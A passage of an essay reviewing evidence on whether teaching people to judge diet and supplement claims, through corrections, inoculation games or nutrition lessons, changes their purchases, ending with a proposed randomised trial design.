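| False claim and detailed correction | $1.67 | 26.6% |

The corrections lowered bids by 18% and 25% compared with the false claim alone. Neither correction group's bids differed reliably from those of people who had never seen the claim, so the corrections may have done little more than undo its effect. The detailed correction was clearly better than the cautious one at discouraging people from spreading the post, but not at lowering bids. Existing attitudes to supplements accounted for about 18% of the variation in bids, and the articles for about 2%.

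In all these experiments, people bid on a product within minutes of reading about it. The results show that a good explanation can reduce what people offer for that product, but not that anyone bought fewer supplements the following month.

### Teaching people to see through diet claims

More recent studies teach people about persuasion tactics instead of the facts about one product. Psychologists call this inoculation, because people practise on weakened examples of misleading claims before they meet real ones. *Inoculation Decreases Uncritical Acceptance of Herbal Product Reporting* (2026), first posted as *Inoculation with a random news generator decreases preferences*, tested a program that produces invented news stories about herbal remedies. The stories use common tactics, such as appeals to nature or tradition and scientific-sounding jargon.

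In the first experiment, 243 people used the program with guidance and practised refuting the stories, and the effects lasted at least ten days. An online version, tested on 439 students and 452 other adults, made participants more critical of a fictitious herbal product and of an unrelated alternative practice, and they said they were less likely to use a range of herbs. This is better evidence of transfer than the gummy sweets study, but it concerns opinions and intentions, not purchases.

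The stories themselves may have put people off. In *Repeated Appeal to Tradition and Use of Pseudoscientific Jargon*, Đokić, Volarević and colleagues (2026) expected such tactics to make fictitious herbal products more attractive, but readers liked the products less. The researchers suspect the arguments were so overdone that they backfired. A trial could test whether inoculation teaches anything more by showing one group the same invented stories without explaining the tactics.

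People may also fail to use the skill when nobody asks them to. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) report in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that inoculation reliably helps people recognise manipulation when they are tested on it, but had only a limited effect on how they dealt with posts in a feed.

Beijing Normal University's *Cognitive and Emotional Inoculation Against Nutrition-Related Misinformation in Young Adults* is a planned trial of 330 people aged 18 to 30, due to finish in June 2027. Two groups will play games about misleading diet posts, and a third will read ordinary advice on healthy eating. The researchers will test how well participants identify and respond to misinformation right after the games or reading and again two weeks later. The registered summary doesn't list purchases or diet among the outcomes.

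### Knowing about food and judging claims about it

The comparison group in the Chinese trial matters because knowing which foods are healthy is different from knowing how to judge a health claim. Someone can know that vegetables are good for them and still believe that celery juice cures eczema. A person who thinks to ask what happened to people who didn't drink the juice may not know how much salt is in bread.

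Most research on education and diet concerns nutrition knowledge. In 2014 Spronk and colleagues reviewed 29 studies in the *British Journal of Nutrition*, and about two thirds found that people who knew more about nutrition ate better. The links were weak and may be due to confounding by income, since people with more money may know more about nutrition and also find it easier to afford good food.

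Differences in education can also make knowledge look more protective than it is. *Consumer Trust and Attitudes Towards Advertisements for Dietary Supplements*, a Polish survey, found that 54% of people who knew little about supplements thought at least one advertisement showed a product with clinically proven effects, compared with 28% of those who knew a lot. But the belief was also less common among people with higher education (31% against 48%). Knowing about supplements may have made people more sceptical, or education may have given them both the knowledge and the scepticism.

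Trials avoid this problem, but they have to measure the right outcome. *Relationships Between Misinformation Variables and Nutritional Health Strategies*, a review of research on nutrition programmes, reports that these programmes improve both knowledge and behaviour, and treats this as evidence that they counter misinformation. Learning what to feed a child may well help parents feed the child better, but it doesn't make them better at judging new claims about food.

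Food labels also work without requiring much reasoning from consumers. A 2019 meta-analysis of 60 studies by Shangguan and colleagues found that labels and similar information reduced people's energy intake by about 7% and raised their vegetable consumption by about 14%. A label supplies the information relevant to one purchase, much as a decision aid does for one screening test.

Labels can mislead too. In *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025) randomly showed 4,403 American adults different labels for fish oil and for a made-up supplement. Phrases such as "heart health" made people more likely to believe that either product prevented or treated heart disease. The experiment measured belief, not purchases, but it would make a good lesson exercise because the phrase doesn't describe what happened to people who took the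 product.

The closest thing to a trial of whether teaching people to appraise claims changes their diet is a very small study by Evans and colleagues. *The relationship between perceptions toward advertising and consumption of energy-dense nutrient-poor foods* describes the study, in which 18 children created campaigns to persuade their parents to buy healthier food. Compared with 21 other children, they reported more motivation to eat fruit and vegetables and easier access to them at home, but they didn't eat more of them. With so few children, the study could have missed a worthwhile change. The children also made advertisements, which is different from judging them.

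### Why lessons might not change the shopping

Price is the best-supported explanation for weak effects. In 2010 Ni Mhurchu and colleagues reported a trial of 1,104 supermarket shoppers in New Zealand. Shoppers received a six-month 12.5% discount on healthier foods, nutrition advice tailored to their shopping, both, or neither. When the discount ended, shoppers who had received it were buying 11% more of the healthier foods than those who hadn't, and six months later they were still buying 5% more. The advice had no detectable effect on purchases. However, it told shoppers which foods to choose, so the trial doesn't show that lessons in judging claims would also fail.

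A high price might improve people's reasoning. In two of the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, some participants read that their imaginary budget for a useless medicine was tight. In the first, these participants gave the medicine to fewer patients and rated it less effective, apparently because they saw more patients recover without it. By the same logic, someone who can't afford a supplement every month has more chances to notice that they feel just as well without it.

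Habit and convenience also affect food choices. ReachMD's *Online Grocery Swap Prompts Improve Diet Quality, Cut Carbon* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,201 American adults used an online grocery shop. Prompts to swap one product for another led to healthier selections, even without a lesson. But people accepted about a quarter of the offers, which was less than one swap per visit. Taste, price and loyalty to a familiar brand could explain the refusals. Researchers could separate these causes by offering swaps at the same price and letting some people taste the alternative first.

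Personal experience probably explains supplement choices better than taste does, since people mostly take supplements for their health. In *Factors Influencing Willingness to Share Health Misinformation Videos on the Internet*, 70% of 150 people said they would probably recommend to a cousin a video that promoted a supplement. One of them had taken elderberry, an ingredient of the supplement, and wrote that "it seemed to stop my cold".

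*Behaviors of consumers, physicians and pharmacists in response to adverse events* reports that 54% of Japanese supplement users who had suffered an ill effect stopped taking the product immediately, but 38% did nothing. Many of the ill effects were mild, so carrying on may have been reasonable. When asked why they hadn't reported the problem to the authorities, 28% said that something else could have caused it. A lesson could encourage people to apply the same sensible doubt when a supplement seems to help.

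Secară and Opre (2026), in *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, had 228 Romanian adults, mostly students, read an article a day for two weeks. Those who alternated between favourable and unfavourable articles about supplements ended with a lower opinion of supplements than they started with (d = 0.50). This suggests that contradictory news can change minds and does not necessarily make people give up on evidence. However, because of a technical error, this group always read an unfavourable article the day before each test. The study measured attitudes, not purchases, and about a third of those who enrolled dropped out.

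News seems to affect which supplements people take, but unevenly. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that the economist Emily Oster found that vitamin E use nearly quadrupled in the decade after the favourable cohort studies of 1993. By contrast, *Press Releases Issued by Supplements Industry Organisations and Non-Industry Organisations* notes that trials showing no benefit from omega-3 supplements had no visible effect on their growing use. Advertising and other news also changed over these periods, so neither trend shows how much of the effect came from the research. If people accept good news about supplements more readily than bad news, lessons should include examples of both.

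### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have taught people to judge claims about diet and then recorded what they bought or ate over the following months. Psychologists writing for the American Psychological Association are still unsure whether, or how much, misinformation affects real behaviour (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*). Teaching people to reject false claims can't change many purchases if those claims influence only a few.

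A trial could recruit shoppers who agree to share their supermarket and pharmacy records, and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would learn to judge claims, the second would receive ordinary nutrition education of the same length, and the third would read which supplements don't work. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of learning to judge claims from the effect of learning about food. Comparing the first and third would show whether learning to judge claims has any benefit beyond being told what doesn't work, especially for products that none of the materials mention.

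The main outcome should be spending, over the following year, on supplements that showed no benefit in good trials. Buying useful supplements, such as folic acid for women who are trying to become pregnant, should count in the lesson's favour, because a lesson that put people off all supplements would do harm. Food choices are harder to score, since a person who reasons well may still eat bacon because they like it. Researchers could instead measure how often people pay extra for a yoghurt labelled as supporting immunity when an otherwise identical plain one is on the same shelf.

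Shopping records miss what people buy elsewhere, so after six months the researchers could offer everyone a thank-you gift of either a bottle of a supplement that the lessons didn't cover or slightly less than its price in cash. They should also test how well people judge new claims. *Development and validation of a tool for detecting misinformation risk* (Ruani, Reiss and Kalea, 2026) describes a way to rate how misleading diet content is, which could help keep the tests equally difficult. If people judged the claims well but bought the same products, the lesson would have worked and something else would be driving their purchases. Giving a random half of each group a discount on the plain yoghurt would show whether price affected what they bought.

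Such a trial would be large but feasible. If 30% of shoppers would normally buy a useless supplement during the year and the lesson reduced this to 25%, a trial with about 1,250 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
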